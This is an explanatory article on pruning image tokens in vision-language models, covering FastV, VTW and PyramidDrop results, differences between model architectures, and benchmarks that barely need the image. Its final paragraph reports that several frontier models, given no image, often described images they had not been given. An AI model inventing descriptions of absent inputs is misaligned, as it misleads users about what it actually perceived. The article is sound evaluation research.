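# Do findings about redundant image tokens hold across families of vision-language models?

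## How vision-language models take in an image, and how their designs differ

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text. Given a street photograph and the question "What colour is the bus?", it generates an answer one word or word fragment at a time. Most of these models join two networks that developers first trained separately: a vision encoder, which converts the picture into a list of vectors, and a large language model, which generates the text. In the introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) counts a third part, usually called the connector, which lets the language model use the visual vectors.

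Language models work on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. The vectors that represent parts of an image are called image tokens. One photograph can produce several hundred or several thousand of them, far more than the number of words in a typical question, and each one requires computation. In 2024, experiments mostly on a single open model, LLaVA-1.5, suggested that the language model takes in an image in its first few layers, after which many or all of the image tokens can be deleted ("pruned") with little loss of performance. Other models produce their image tokens differently, feed them in at other places and are trained differently. Whether the LLaVA-1.5 result holds for them has to be tested, and the details of their design affect the answer.

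### One image through LLaVA-1.5

Liu, Li and colleagues built LLaVA-1.5 from two existing networks, CLIP's vision encoder and the chat-tuned language model Vicuna (*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). CLIP's developers had trained the encoder to match images with captions. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026).

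The software first converts the picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 rows of 24, or 576 patches, and turns each patch into a vector. The encoder's layers then let every patch exchange information with every other patch. The resulting patch vectors can carry information about distant parts of the picture, so deleting one later differs from painting over a 14-pixel square.

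The vision encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The language model needs longer vectors, with 5,120 numbers each in the 13-billion-parameter version (*X-LLaVA*, 2024), so a connector converts them to that length. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the first LLaVA, whose connector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 instead uses a two-layer MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is two such matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The MLP processes each vector separately, so it also outputs 576 vectors.

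Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Feather the Throttle*, put the whole procedure into three steps:

- The encoder f turns the image x into z = f(x), a table of n rows (one per patch) and d_vision columns.
- The connector p turns z into h = p(z), which still has n rows but now d_text columns, the width of the language model.
- The language model LM generates the answer y = LM([h; prompt]), where the square brackets mean that the image tokens and the prompt's text tokens form one sequence.

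From here on, the language model processes image tokens and text tokens in the same way, but the image tokens match no entries in its vocabulary. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes them as "soft prompts", vectors that act like part of a prompt.

*An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the fixed layout of the sequence when the model is in use. The system prompt, a standard text about how the assistant should behave, comes first, followed by the image tokens, the user's question and the answer as it grows. In the paper's sample of captioning and question-answering tasks, image tokens made up 64% of the input on average.

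### What happens inside the decoder

The language model in these systems is a decoder, a stack of identically structured layers. Each layer first updates every token's vector through attention, which moves information between tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which transforms each vector separately.

For the attention step, the layer computes three new vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j that i may draw on, and turns the results into positive weights:

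αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and m runs over the tokens that token i may attend to. The weight αᵢⱼ is the attention score that token j receives from token i. Token i's update is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its score. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and studies often average the scores over heads.

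The attention scores that one token assigns always sum to 1, so if the system prompt receives a large share, less remains for the image, whatever the image contains. It also matters whether one counts the image's total share or the average per image token. If the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 together received half of all attention, they would still average less than 0.001 each. Chen and colleagues measured both the total and the average.

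Decoders also work in causal order: a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, never on later ones. Encoders have no such restriction, a contrast that *Adapting LLaMA Decoder to Vision Transformer* (2024) lays out. In LLaVA-1.5's layout the image comes before the question, so nothing from the question can reach the image tokens. Their vectors are the same at every layer whether the user asks about the bus or about the weather. The question tokens, by contrast, can draw on the entire image, and so can the answer tokens. (In training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues put the image before or after the first question at random.)

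The model runs in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the decoder processes the whole prompt, including the image tokens, in one pass, and the software stores every token's keys and values at every layer. The model then uses the last prompt token's vector to produce the first token of the answer. In the second phase, generation, only the newest token passes through the layers, and it attends to the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. Hugging Face's documentation for *Mllama*, one of the models in the table below, describes using this store to speed up generation.

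A single-token answer, such as "yes" or "B", comes directly from prefill. A fifty-token caption needs about fifty further passes, each of which can attend to the image tokens if those tokens have been kept. A test with one-word answers therefore covers only part of what the image tokens might do.

Attention by itself does not account for word order. Most current decoders add this information through rotary position encoding, or RoPE. Before taking the dot product, the layer rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position in the sequence. The dot product depends only on the difference between the two rotations, so the score reflects the content of the two tokens and the distance between them. Scores tend to shrink as that distance grows, a property Endo and colleagues call long-term decay. This suits text, where nearby words usually matter more.

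This is less obviously true for an image. LLaVA-1.5 orders its patches row by row from the top left, so horizontal neighbours are one position apart and vertical neighbours are 24 apart. The top-left patch is 575 positions further from the question than the bottom-right patch. Alibaba's Qwen models use a variant of RoPE that gives each token three position numbers, for time, height and width. For text tokens the three numbers are equal, and the variant works like ordinary RoPE, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains.

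### Seven designs

| Model | Connector | Image tokens | Resolution | Where image features enter | Parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two-layer MLP | 576 | Fixed, 336 × 336 pixels | Decoder input | MLP first, then MLP and decoder; encoder frozen |
| LLaVA-NeXT | MLP, reused from LLaVA-1.5 | Up to 2,880 | Tiling: two to four crops plus an overview | Decoder input | Connector first, then the full model |
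| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | Small fixed set | Fixed, 224 × 224 pixels | Decoder input | Q-Former only |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Two-layer MLP that merges 2 × 2 patches | Grows with image size | Dynamic | Decoder input | Encoder first, then all parts |
| InternVL3 | MLP | Grows with number of crops | Tiling: crops plus the whole image | Decoder input | All parts together |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | Cross-attention layers | Up to about 6,400, outside the text sequence | Tiling: up to four tiles | After every fourth decoder layer | Encoder and cross-attention layers; decoder frozen |
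| Qwen3-VL | Two-layer MLP that merges 2 × 2 patches, plus extra mergers | Grows with image size | Dynamic | Decoder input and first three decoder layers | MLP first, then all parts |

Models differ most visibly in the number of tokens they use for an image. A fixed-resolution model shrinks every picture to the same size, which makes small print harder to read. LLaVA-NeXT avoids this by cutting a large image into crops and encoding each one separately, a method called tiling. Its developers' announcement, LLaVA (2024), lists the permitted grids, including a two-by-two grid for images of 672 by 672 pixels. Four crops of 576 tokens make 2,304. The model also encodes a reduced version of the whole picture, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes. This brings the total to 2,880. Deleting half of the image tokens would leave 288 in LLaVA-1.5 and 1,440 in LLaVA-NeXT, so the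 same percentage cut can leave very different amounts of detail. InternVL3 also combines higher-resolution crops with the original image, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025).

The Qwen models use dynamic resolution, meaning that their encoder accepts images of varying size. The number of tokens grows with the image's area, so an image twice as wide and twice as high yields four times as many. To limit this number, the connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3-VL kept this connector from Qwen2.5-VL. The merging may remove some of the redundancy between neighbouring patches before the tokens reach the decoder. InstructBLIP's Q-Former goes further and condenses the whole image into a small set of vectors, which need not correspond to places in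 the image.

Unlike models with the common layout, Llama 3.2 Vision never adds its image vectors to the text sequence. Instead, it places extra cross-attention layers between the ordinary decoder layers, with text tokens supplying the queries and the image supplying the keys and values. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes this design, and the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, confirms that an adapter of this kind connects the image encoder to the existing text model Llama 3.1. The settings in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2_vision._model_builders* give 32 decoder layers with cross-attention at every fourth, so image information enters at eight points. They also give tiles of 560 pixels and patches of 14, which makes 1,600 patches per tile and 6,400 for four tiles. Because the decoder's own sequence contains no image vectors, deleting the image tokens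 after layer 2 has no direct equivalent in this model.

Qwen3-VL falls in between. Its image tokens are part of the sequence, as in LLaVA-1.5, but the model also adds features from other depths of the encoder to them at the first three decoder layers, a technique known as DeepStack. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that these features cover the same grid with the same number of tokens as the image features at the decoder's input, so adding them doesn't lengthen the sequence. Image tokens in Qwen3-VL therefore keep receiving new visual content from the encoder during the first decoder layers, whereas those in LLaVA-1.5 receive all of it at the input.

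The models differ in which parts are trained and how much data is used. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-text pairs to train the connector and 665,000 instruction examples for the second stage. Training took about 26 hours on one machine with eight processors. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL's connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then all parts together on roughly two trillion more. Meta trained Llama 3.2 Vision on 6 billion image-text pairs and kept its language model frozen throughout so that its text abilities would not change.

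Layer numbers are not directly comparable across models, because the models differ in depth. The decoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, while *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) lists 28 for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 36 for the 4- and 8-billion versions. Layer 16 is therefore halfway through LLaVA-1.5-7B, past the middle of the smallest of these Qwen3-VL models, and before the middle of the two larger ones.

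Models tend to differ in all these ways at once. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL have different encoders, resolutions, training data and points where image features enter the decoder, so if a finding holds in one and fails in the other, the comparison alone cannot show which difference is responsible. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT differ less, at least in the versions that share the Vicuna decoder, but LLaVA-NeXT still combines tiling with new training data and an encoder that is no longer frozen.

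### The kinds of test

Benchmarks for these models differ in how much of the image a correct answer requires, and in how long that answer is.

Yes/no tests require the shortest answers. In POPE, the model says whether a given object is in the picture, to catch models that report absent objects. In VSR, it judges whether a statement about spatial relations is true. Blind guessing gets about half of the answers right if both answers are equally common. In multiple-choice tests, such as ScienceQA, AI2D (scientific diagrams) and MMBench, the model picks a letter. MMBench repeats its questions with the options in a different order so that a model gets no credit for habitually choosing "A".

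Open questions let the model choose its own wording, though most still call for only a word or two. VQAv2 and GQA ask about everyday photographs. VizWiz collects questions from visually impaired people, some of which cannot be answered from the picture. Liu and colleagues end these short-answer questions with the instruction "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench instead call for conversational replies, which another language model, GPT-4, grades.

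Tests of text reading include TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and DocVQA, which asks about documents. Some TextVQA evaluations put the output of a separate text-recognition program into the prompt, so the model can find the answer there without reading the text in the image. Endo and colleagues left that output out, so their TextVQA scores are not comparable with scores from evaluations that include it.

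In localization tasks, the model receives a description, such as "the man on the left in the red jacket", and must return the coordinates of a box around the object. Descriptions in RefCOCO are short and often mention position, those in RefCOCO+ focus on appearance, and those in RefCOCOg are longer and more detailed. OCID-Ref uses cluttered scenes for robots. A rough impression of the image is of little use in these tasks because the box has to match the object's edges.

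In captioning, the model describes the whole image, usually in one sentence. Chen and colleagues tested this on two datasets, Nocaps and Flickr30k, and scored the results with CIDEr. This metric measures how much the model's wording overlaps with captions written by people, giving more weight to rarer phrases. A caption can therefore score well while leaving out much of the image, provided the human captions leave it out too.

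## The original findings and the four claims inside them

Three papers from 2024 supplied most of the evidence that a decoder can work without many of its image tokens. Each proposed a method for reducing the computation needed to run vision-language models and tested it mainly on LLaVA models. FastV deletes some of the image tokens after an early layer. Visual tokens withdrawal (VTW) deletes all of them about halfway through the decoder, and PyramidDrop deletes them in stages.

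### How much attention the image receives

FastV began with a measurement of attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Chen and colleagues sampled 1,000 image-text pairs from the datasets Flickr30k (captions), A-OKVQA (questions that call for general knowledge), MMMU (college-level exam questions) and PCA-Bench (decisions in driving, household-robot and game scenes). They had the model respond to each pair and recorded, for every response token at every layer, how much of its attention went to the system prompt, the image, the user's instruction and the response so far.

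They computed two quantities from these records. Let A(i, ℓ) be the total attention from response token i to all image tokens in layer ℓ.

- Attention allocation is the sum over the response: λ(ℓ) = Σᵢ A(i, ℓ).
- Attention efficiency is the allocation divided by the number of image tokens: ε(ℓ) = λ(ℓ) / 576.

The same calculations apply to the system prompt and the other groups, each with its own token count. "Efficiency" is an odd name for the second quantity, which is the average attention per token and does not measure how useful that attention is.

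Chen and colleagues called the first two layers shallow and the remaining 30 deep. In the shallow layers, an image token received about half as much attention as a system-prompt token. In the deep layers, it received 0.21% as much. The system prompt received 85% of all attention in those layers, although its text is the same for every image.

The ratio of 472 is per token, which makes the image's total share of attention look smaller than it is. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) counts 35 tokens in the system prompt. If those 35 tokens get 85% of the attention, each gets about 2.4%. An image token gets 1/472 of that, or about 0.005%, so 576 image tokens together get about 3%. In the same paper's own measurement, on 400 examples from a different mix of benchmarks, the image got 5% of the attention in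 the middle and deep layers.

Even the image's 3% of attention may matter more than it seems to, because an attention score is only the weight on a value vector, and the vector's length matters too (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). Language models tend to give a lot of attention to the first tokens of any sequence, whatever those tokens mean, and researchers call such tokens attention sinks. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's value vector is small, and the attention it receives may carry no information. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also reports small value vectors at two sink tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative of LLaVA-1.5's decoder. Across the five models in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), value vectors at the sink were 3 to 10 times shorter than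 typical ones. If the system prompt's value vectors were all ten times shorter than the image's, the image's 3% would contribute about a third as much as the system prompt's 85%.

Chen and colleagues proposed another explanation, that in the shallow layers a few "anchor tokens" outside the image gather the image information relevant to the instruction, and that the deep layers attend to these anchors instead of the image. The system prompt cannot contain such anchors, because it comes before the image in the sequence and no image information reaches it. Instruction or response tokens could still be anchors. One of the paper's experiments also fits the sink explanation better. After the first half of the system prompt was deleted, the Nocaps captioning score fell from about 100 to 17.5 and the model no longer gave valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so the decoder evidently needs those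 tokens even though they contain no information about the image.

### Deleting half the image tokens after layer 2

The FastV procedure has two settings, the pruning layer K and the pruning ratio R:

1. Run the first K decoder layers on the full sequence.
2. For each image token, compute the average attention it receives from all other tokens.
3. Rank the image tokens by this average and delete the lowest share R.
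4. Run the remaining layers on the shorter sequence.

Later papers do not always use "FastV" in exactly this sense. *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the ranking as using only the attention of the final text token. Lin and colleagues note that the original version selects image tokens afresh for each generated token, so a patch dropped for one word of a caption can return for the next.

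Chen and colleagues estimate the cost of one decoder layer as

C(n) = 4nd² + 2n²d + 2ndm

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of each token's vector and m the width of the feed-forward network's inner layer. The first term covers the four matrices that produce queries, keys, values and the attention output, the second the attention step itself, and the third the feed-forward network. With T layers in total, the pruned model's share of the full cost is

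[K · C(n) + (T − K) · C((1 − R)n)] / [T · C(n)]

LLaVA-1.5-7B has d = 4,096, m = 11,008 and T = 32. C is about 93.3 billion operations for 576 tokens and about 46.0 billion for 288. With K = 2 and R = 50%, the share is therefore (2 × 93.3 + 30 × 46.0) / (32 × 93.3), or about 52%.

The paper's results table gives 55%. The difference disappears if the sequence has 612 tokens, 36 of them text tokens that FastV never deletes. *PyramidDrop* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also corrects the formula's last term to 3ndm, because the feed-forward network in Llama-type decoders has three matrices, but this hardly changes the ratio. It gives 3.82 trillion operations for the full model and 2.01 trillion, or 53% of that, for FastV.

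The scores below are for K = 2, with CIDEr for the two captioning datasets and accuracy for A-OKVQA and MMMU.

| Model | Image tokens deleted | Nocaps | Flickr30k | A-OKVQA | MMMU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75% | 94.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 34.8 | 67.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90% | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 55.2 |
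| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 102.8 | 73.0 | 82.0 | 36.4 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50% | 103.1 | 73.4 | 81.0 | 36.7 | 73.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75% | 100.5 | 72.5 | 80.9 | 38.1 | 73.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 90% | 87.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 36.3 | 65.3 |

Deleting 50% of the image tokens causes almost no loss, and the 13B model also kept its scores on ScienceQA, SEED-Bench and the text-reading test OCR-VQA. Deleting a random half did almost as well on the 7B model. In small runs, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat lost slightly more than the LLaVA models. At 90%, the 7B model's relative score drops to 79% and the 13B model's to 89%.

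The tasks respond unevenly, which the average does not show. With 90% of the image tokens deleted, the 7B model loses more than a third of its Flickr30k score, while its MMMU score rises by 0.2. The layer where the tokens are deleted also matters. At 90% deletion, moving K from layer 2 to layer 3 raises the average from 55.2 to 62.4, and layer 5 gives 63.1. It is unclear from the scores why the one extra layer helps. Image information may have moved to tokens that survive the cut, or the ranking may be better a layer later.

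*STAR* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reran FastV on LLaVA-1.5-7B with other benchmarks and found a similar curve. The VQAv2 score was 78.5 with all tokens, 77.7 with 288, 72.4 with 115 and 65.2 with 58. So the original result holds on the original model at moderate pruning ratios, but the exact scores vary between papers. On GQA, Guo and colleagues report 55.2 for FastV with 115 tokens left, while Xing and colleagues report 52.7 with an average of 192 tokens per layer, even though their unpruned scores agree to within 0.1.

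### Deleting all of them, or deleting in stages

VTW deletes every image token from layer K on, so it needs no ranking. To choose K, Lin and colleagues take 20 examples from the target dataset and compare the model's output probabilities with and without the deletion, first for K = 5, then 6, and so on. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first layer with a divergence below 0.003 becomes K. On ScienceQA, this rule gives K = 15 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. For their main comparison, however, they set K by hand to 16 for the 7B models and 20 for the 13B model, so that VTW would use less computation than FastV.

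LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores barely changed when it had no image tokens in the second half of its decoder. It scored 85.96 (previously 85.83) on POPE, 64.00 (64.09) on MMBench and 1,872 (1,866) on MME, a broad test of yes/no questions. LLaVA-NeXT-7B did equally well. The choice of layer did matter, since LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score fell to 76 when K was drawn at random between 8 and 24. In short runs on Qwen2-VL-2B and InternVL2-4B, reported in an appendix, the largest drop was 2.6%, on MMBench. Nearly all the questions in these benchmarks require a yes, a no or the letter of an option.

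Lin and colleagues explain the result by "information migration", in which text tokens absorb the visual information in the early layers, making the image tokens redundant in later layers. They tested this on MME with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Image tokens in the first half of the decoder | Image tokens in the second half | MME score |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | 1,866 |
| None | None | 971 |
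| Blank white image | None | 845 |
| Original image | None | 1,872 |

The last row is good evidence that the text tokens hold what MME requires by layer 16, since nothing else could supply it after that. It is weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the information migrates "within the first few layers", because it could have moved as late as layer 15. VTW also keeps the image tokens in the first half of the layers for every newly generated token, so a long answer can keep drawing on the image as each word is generated. The test therefore doesn't show that the question tokens have absorbed everything before the answer begins.

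Xing and colleagues varied both how many image tokens they deleted and the layer after which they deleted them. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA and, after layer 2, 8, 16 or 24, kept only the image tokens that received the most attention from the text. After layer 2, the score was sensitive to deletion at every ratio they tried. After layer 16, keeping 10% of the image tokens caused no obvious decline, and after layer 24, the number kept hardly affected the score.

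PyramidDrop follows this pattern. It divides the 32 layers into four stages of eight and halves the number of image tokens at the end of each stage, ranking them by the attention they get from the last token of the instruction. The stages process 576, 288, 144 and 72 tokens, or 270 on average. Over seven benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 67.5 without pruning, 67.1 with PyramidDrop and 66.4 with FastV, which required slightly more computation. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the corresponding averages were 70.9, 70.5 and 70.1. The losses were larger when Xing and colleagues cut LLaVA-1.5-7B to an average of 64 tokens per layer. Its relative score fell to 87.6% with PyramidDrop and 73.7% with FastV.

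### Four claims

These papers contain four claims that need separate tests:

- **Attention claim:** in deep decoder layers, image tokens receive very little attention.
- **Removal claim:** software can delete many image tokens, chosen by attention, after an early layer with little loss.
- **Withdrawal claim:** from some later layer on, it can delete all of them with little loss.
- **Transfer claim:** removal works because text tokens have already taken up the image's information in the early layers.

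Each of these claims can be true while another is false. Even if the text absorbs the image early, it doesn't follow that the later layers ignore the image or that deleting it is safe.

The share of attention that image tokens receive does not determine whether they can be removed safely. When a model is asked for the total on a photographed receipt, the image may get only 4% of the attention in the deep layers, but if that 4% brings in the digits, deleting the tokens ruins the answer. In a photo that is mostly blue sky, a hundred tokens may have nearly the same value vector, so removing fifty of them would do little harm even if the image received half of all attention.

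Removing image tokens can also leave accuracy intact when the task is easy, even if no image information has moved to the text tokens. The 7B model's MMMU score did not fall when FastV deleted 90% of the image tokens. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, ScienceQA accuracy was 69.6 with all 576 tokens and 70.2 with 29. Most of those questions probably never depended on the deleted tokens, so the scores are weak evidence that the text tokens had taken in the image information by layer 2. On harder questions, the surviving image tokens may supply the answer directly in the deep layers, also without early transfer.

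Tolerating the removal of some image tokens and tolerating the withdrawal of all of them are also separate properties. LLaVA-1.5-7B keeps its POPE score when it loses every image token halfway through its layers, but it loses about ten points on the same benchmark when FastV removes 90% of them after layer 2. Another model might manage with half its image tokens but need that half until the last layers. Wu and colleagues later found that the layer at which all image tokens can be safely deleted varies with the task and the model.

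Two of the claims are firmly connected, because a model that has no image tokens left after layer K and still does better than it would without any image must hold image information in its text tokens by then. Successful withdrawal on a demanding task is therefore evidence that image information has reached the text tokens by layer K, though K need not be an early layer. But such transfer does not show that the image tokens can be withdrawn. By layer 5 the text tokens may hold "a bus in a street", while the model still needs the image tokens at layer 20 to read the number plate.

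### What a replication would have to show

To test the attention claim on another model, a study should report the image's total share of attention at each layer as well as the average per token. A ratio like 472 depends heavily on the number of image tokens. If the image receives 5% of the attention, the average per token is one-fifth as large with LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880 image tokens as with 576. Even a tiny total would confirm only the attention claim, because how much the image contributes also depends on the value vectors.

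Testing the removal claim requires pruned and unpruned scores from the same model and software, on questions the model cannot answer without the image. Popular benchmarks are often poor tests of the claim. In *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) pruned tokens at random in ten separate runs. On MMBench, POPE and MME, over 80% of the questions the full model had answered correctly stayed correct in at least eight runs. Total scores can also hide damage, because pruning turns some wrong answers into right ones. When Qwen3-VL-8B kept 20% of its image tokens, the rate of wrong answers becoming right was 7.76%, and the rate of right answers becoming wrong was 8.85%. A better measure is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after pruning.

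Because the removal claim specifies tokens "chosen by attention", it also needs a comparison with random pruning. Suo, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Pruning All-Rounder* that attention-based selection beats random pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B when only 10 to 30% of the tokens remain, although they found even better selections by adding noise to FastV's ranking. A failed replication is harder to interpret. If FastV fails on a new model, the model's image tokens may still be highly redundant, but attention may be a poor guide to which ones matter. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, FastV had to keep 270 tokens to preserve 95% of the correct answers, while a newer method, CDPruner, needed 16.

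A test of withdrawal would delete all image tokens after each layer in turn to find the information horizon, the layer from which deletion no longer lowers the score. The horizon should be given as a fraction of the decoder's depth. The tests should include reading small text, localization and long answers, because these tasks may need image tokens in later layers than yes/no questions do.

Benchmark scores alone cannot fully establish the transfer claim. Testing it also requires interfering with the transfer, for example by preventing text tokens from attending to image tokens in chosen layers. If early transfer explains why removal works, blocking this attention in early layers should ruin a pruned model's answers, while blocking it in later layers should do little harm. If blocking it in later layers ruins the answers, the model was still relying on the image tokens that survived pruning.

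## Benchmarks that barely need the image

An unchanged score after pruning shows that the deleted image tokens were redundant only if the test depended on what they contained. In an example from Endo and colleagues, the question is "What animal is in front of the trees?", and the model still answers "cow" after FastV has deleted most of the image tokens. A few patches of the cow are enough to answer that question, so the correct answer doesn't show that the model could still read the number on the cow's ear tag.

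### Small losses on most tasks, collapse on a few

Endo and colleagues ran FastV on 12 benchmarks with a model built much like LLaVA-1.5. The model combines the SigLIP vision encoder, an MLP connector and the Llama 2 7B decoder, and was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples. The scores below are for K = 3 and R = 75%, and the last column gives the loss as a share of the unpruned score.

| Benchmark | Task | All image tokens | 75% deleted | Loss |
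|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | Judging spatial statements | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |
| AI2D | Scientific diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| TallyQA | Counting objects | 59.3 | 57.1 | 3.7% |
| POPE | Presence of objects | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
| VizWiz | Questions from visually impaired people | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
| GQA | Everyday photographs | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
| VQAv2 | Everyday photographs | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
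| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
| OCID-Ref | Localization | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO | Localization | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | Localization | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | Localization | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0% |

The results in the first seven rows support the removal claim well, but the localization results contradict it even at moderate pruning ratios. Deleting half of the image tokens lowered the average localization score by 45%.

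Part of this collapse occurs because FastV's ranking at such an early layer keeps mostly tokens from the bottom of the image. That makes it more surprising that the model still counted objects and judged spatial relations almost as well as before, despite losing most of the upper part of the image.

Earlier reports found a much smaller loss on TextVQA. Endo and colleagues point out that some earlier studies, including the PyramidDrop paper, had put machine-read text from the image into the prompt, which can reveal the answer. This weakens the layer-by-layer experiment by Xing and colleagues, who used TextVQA to show that LLaVA-1.5-7B hardly needs its image tokens after layer 16.

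How much pruning lowers localization scores depends on the vision encoder. After the same pruning, the average localization score was 5.9 with SigLIP alone and 27.2 when Endo and colleagues combined SigLIP with a second encoder, DINOv2.

### Deleting the same tokens before the decoder

Endo and colleagues considered two explanations for the small losses. Perhaps later tokens take up the important information during the first three layers, before FastV deletes its source. Or perhaps the surviving image tokens are enough to answer most of the questions. To separate the two, they compared three runs:

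1. Run FastV as usual and record which image tokens survive the cut after layer 3.
2. Run the model again with only those tokens, deleting all the others before the first decoder layer.
3. Run the model with no image tokens at all.

In the first run, the question tokens can use the whole image for three layers, while in the second they never have access to the deleted tokens. If early transfer explained FastV's good scores, the second run should have done much worse, but it did about as well as the first on every task.

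This is strong evidence against the transfer claim as an explanation of FastV's results, at least in this model. The information that text tokens gather over three layers from the tokens about to be pruned adds little to the score. The experiment doesn't rule out transfer in later layers, which is needed to explain the withdrawal results at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5.

Endo and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks do not require a detailed understanding of the image. Their control does not rule out the possibility that a surviving token from the bottom of the image carries some information about the top, because patches exchange information in the vision encoder. If so, that information is coarse, because it was not enough for localization or for reading text.

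Another of their experiments supports the view that the questions are undemanding. They kept every image token but shuffled the position information, so the decoder no longer had the correct position of each patch. The average localization score fell from 53.2 to 8.0, while GQA fell only from 63.3 to 60.3. VSR, which tests spatial relations, fell from 63.3 to 59.2, but guessing scores about 50, so this model had only about 13 points to lose.

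### What a blind test can detect

The standard check on a visual benchmark is a blind test, in which the model answers the questions without the image. Endo and colleagues' third run was a blind test, and scores dropped substantially on most of the benchmarks. The exceptions were VizWiz and AI2D.

Most of these benchmarks thus pass a blind test, which only compares having the image with having no image. The test detects questions that can be answered without the image, but misses those that need very little of it. The question about the cow passes easily because a model without the photograph would have to guess among many animals, even though it can answer correctly with a handful of image tokens.

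Models can do fairly well on some popular benchmarks even in the blind test, where they answer without the image. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) reports scores with and without images for 16 vision-language models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model used for most of the original pruning results.

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Blind score as a share of the full score |
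|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 68.7 | 64.1 | 93% |
| AI2D | 55.6 | 48.7 | 88% |
| MMMU | 34.4 | 29.9 | 87% |
| MathVista | 23.6 | 20.3 | 86% |
| SEED-Bench | 65.6 | 37.5 | 57% |
| MMBench | 65.0 | 19.5 | 30% |

On ScienceQA, LLaVA-1.5-7B would have a relative score of 93% after losing the entire image. The unchanged ScienceQA and MMMU scores under heavy pruning, which Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues reported, are therefore almost worthless as evidence of redundancy. A more informative measure is the share of the image's benefit that survives:

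(pruned score − blind score) / (full score − blind score)

If a pruned model scored 66.4 on ScienceQA, its relative score would be 97%, but by the second measure it would have lost half of what the image contributes.

Models can sometimes answer without the image because general knowledge is enough, as for "What is the capital of Nebraska?", or because the question gives the answer away, as in "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Test questions can also end up in the training data. To estimate how common such questions are, the same paper tested eight language models on benchmark questions without the images. For 57.2% of ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of AI2D questions, at least six of the eight models answered correctly.

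To address this, the paper introduces a new benchmark called MMStar. Its developers started with 22,401 questions from six existing benchmarks and kept the 11,607 that at most two of the eight language models could answer. Three experts then selected 1,500 that depend on the image. Without images, language models score close to chance (24.6%) on these questions.

MMStar does reward detail to some extent. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 46.1 at its low-resolution setting and 57.1 at high resolution. MMStar has a different weakness in pruning studies on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The unpruned model scores only 30.3, which is so close to chance that pruning can hardly lower it, so a stable score would show very little.

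Newer models answer even more questions without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images or video, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average and often described images they had not been given. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Blind tests that use such a prompt therefore underestimate how well models can do without the image.

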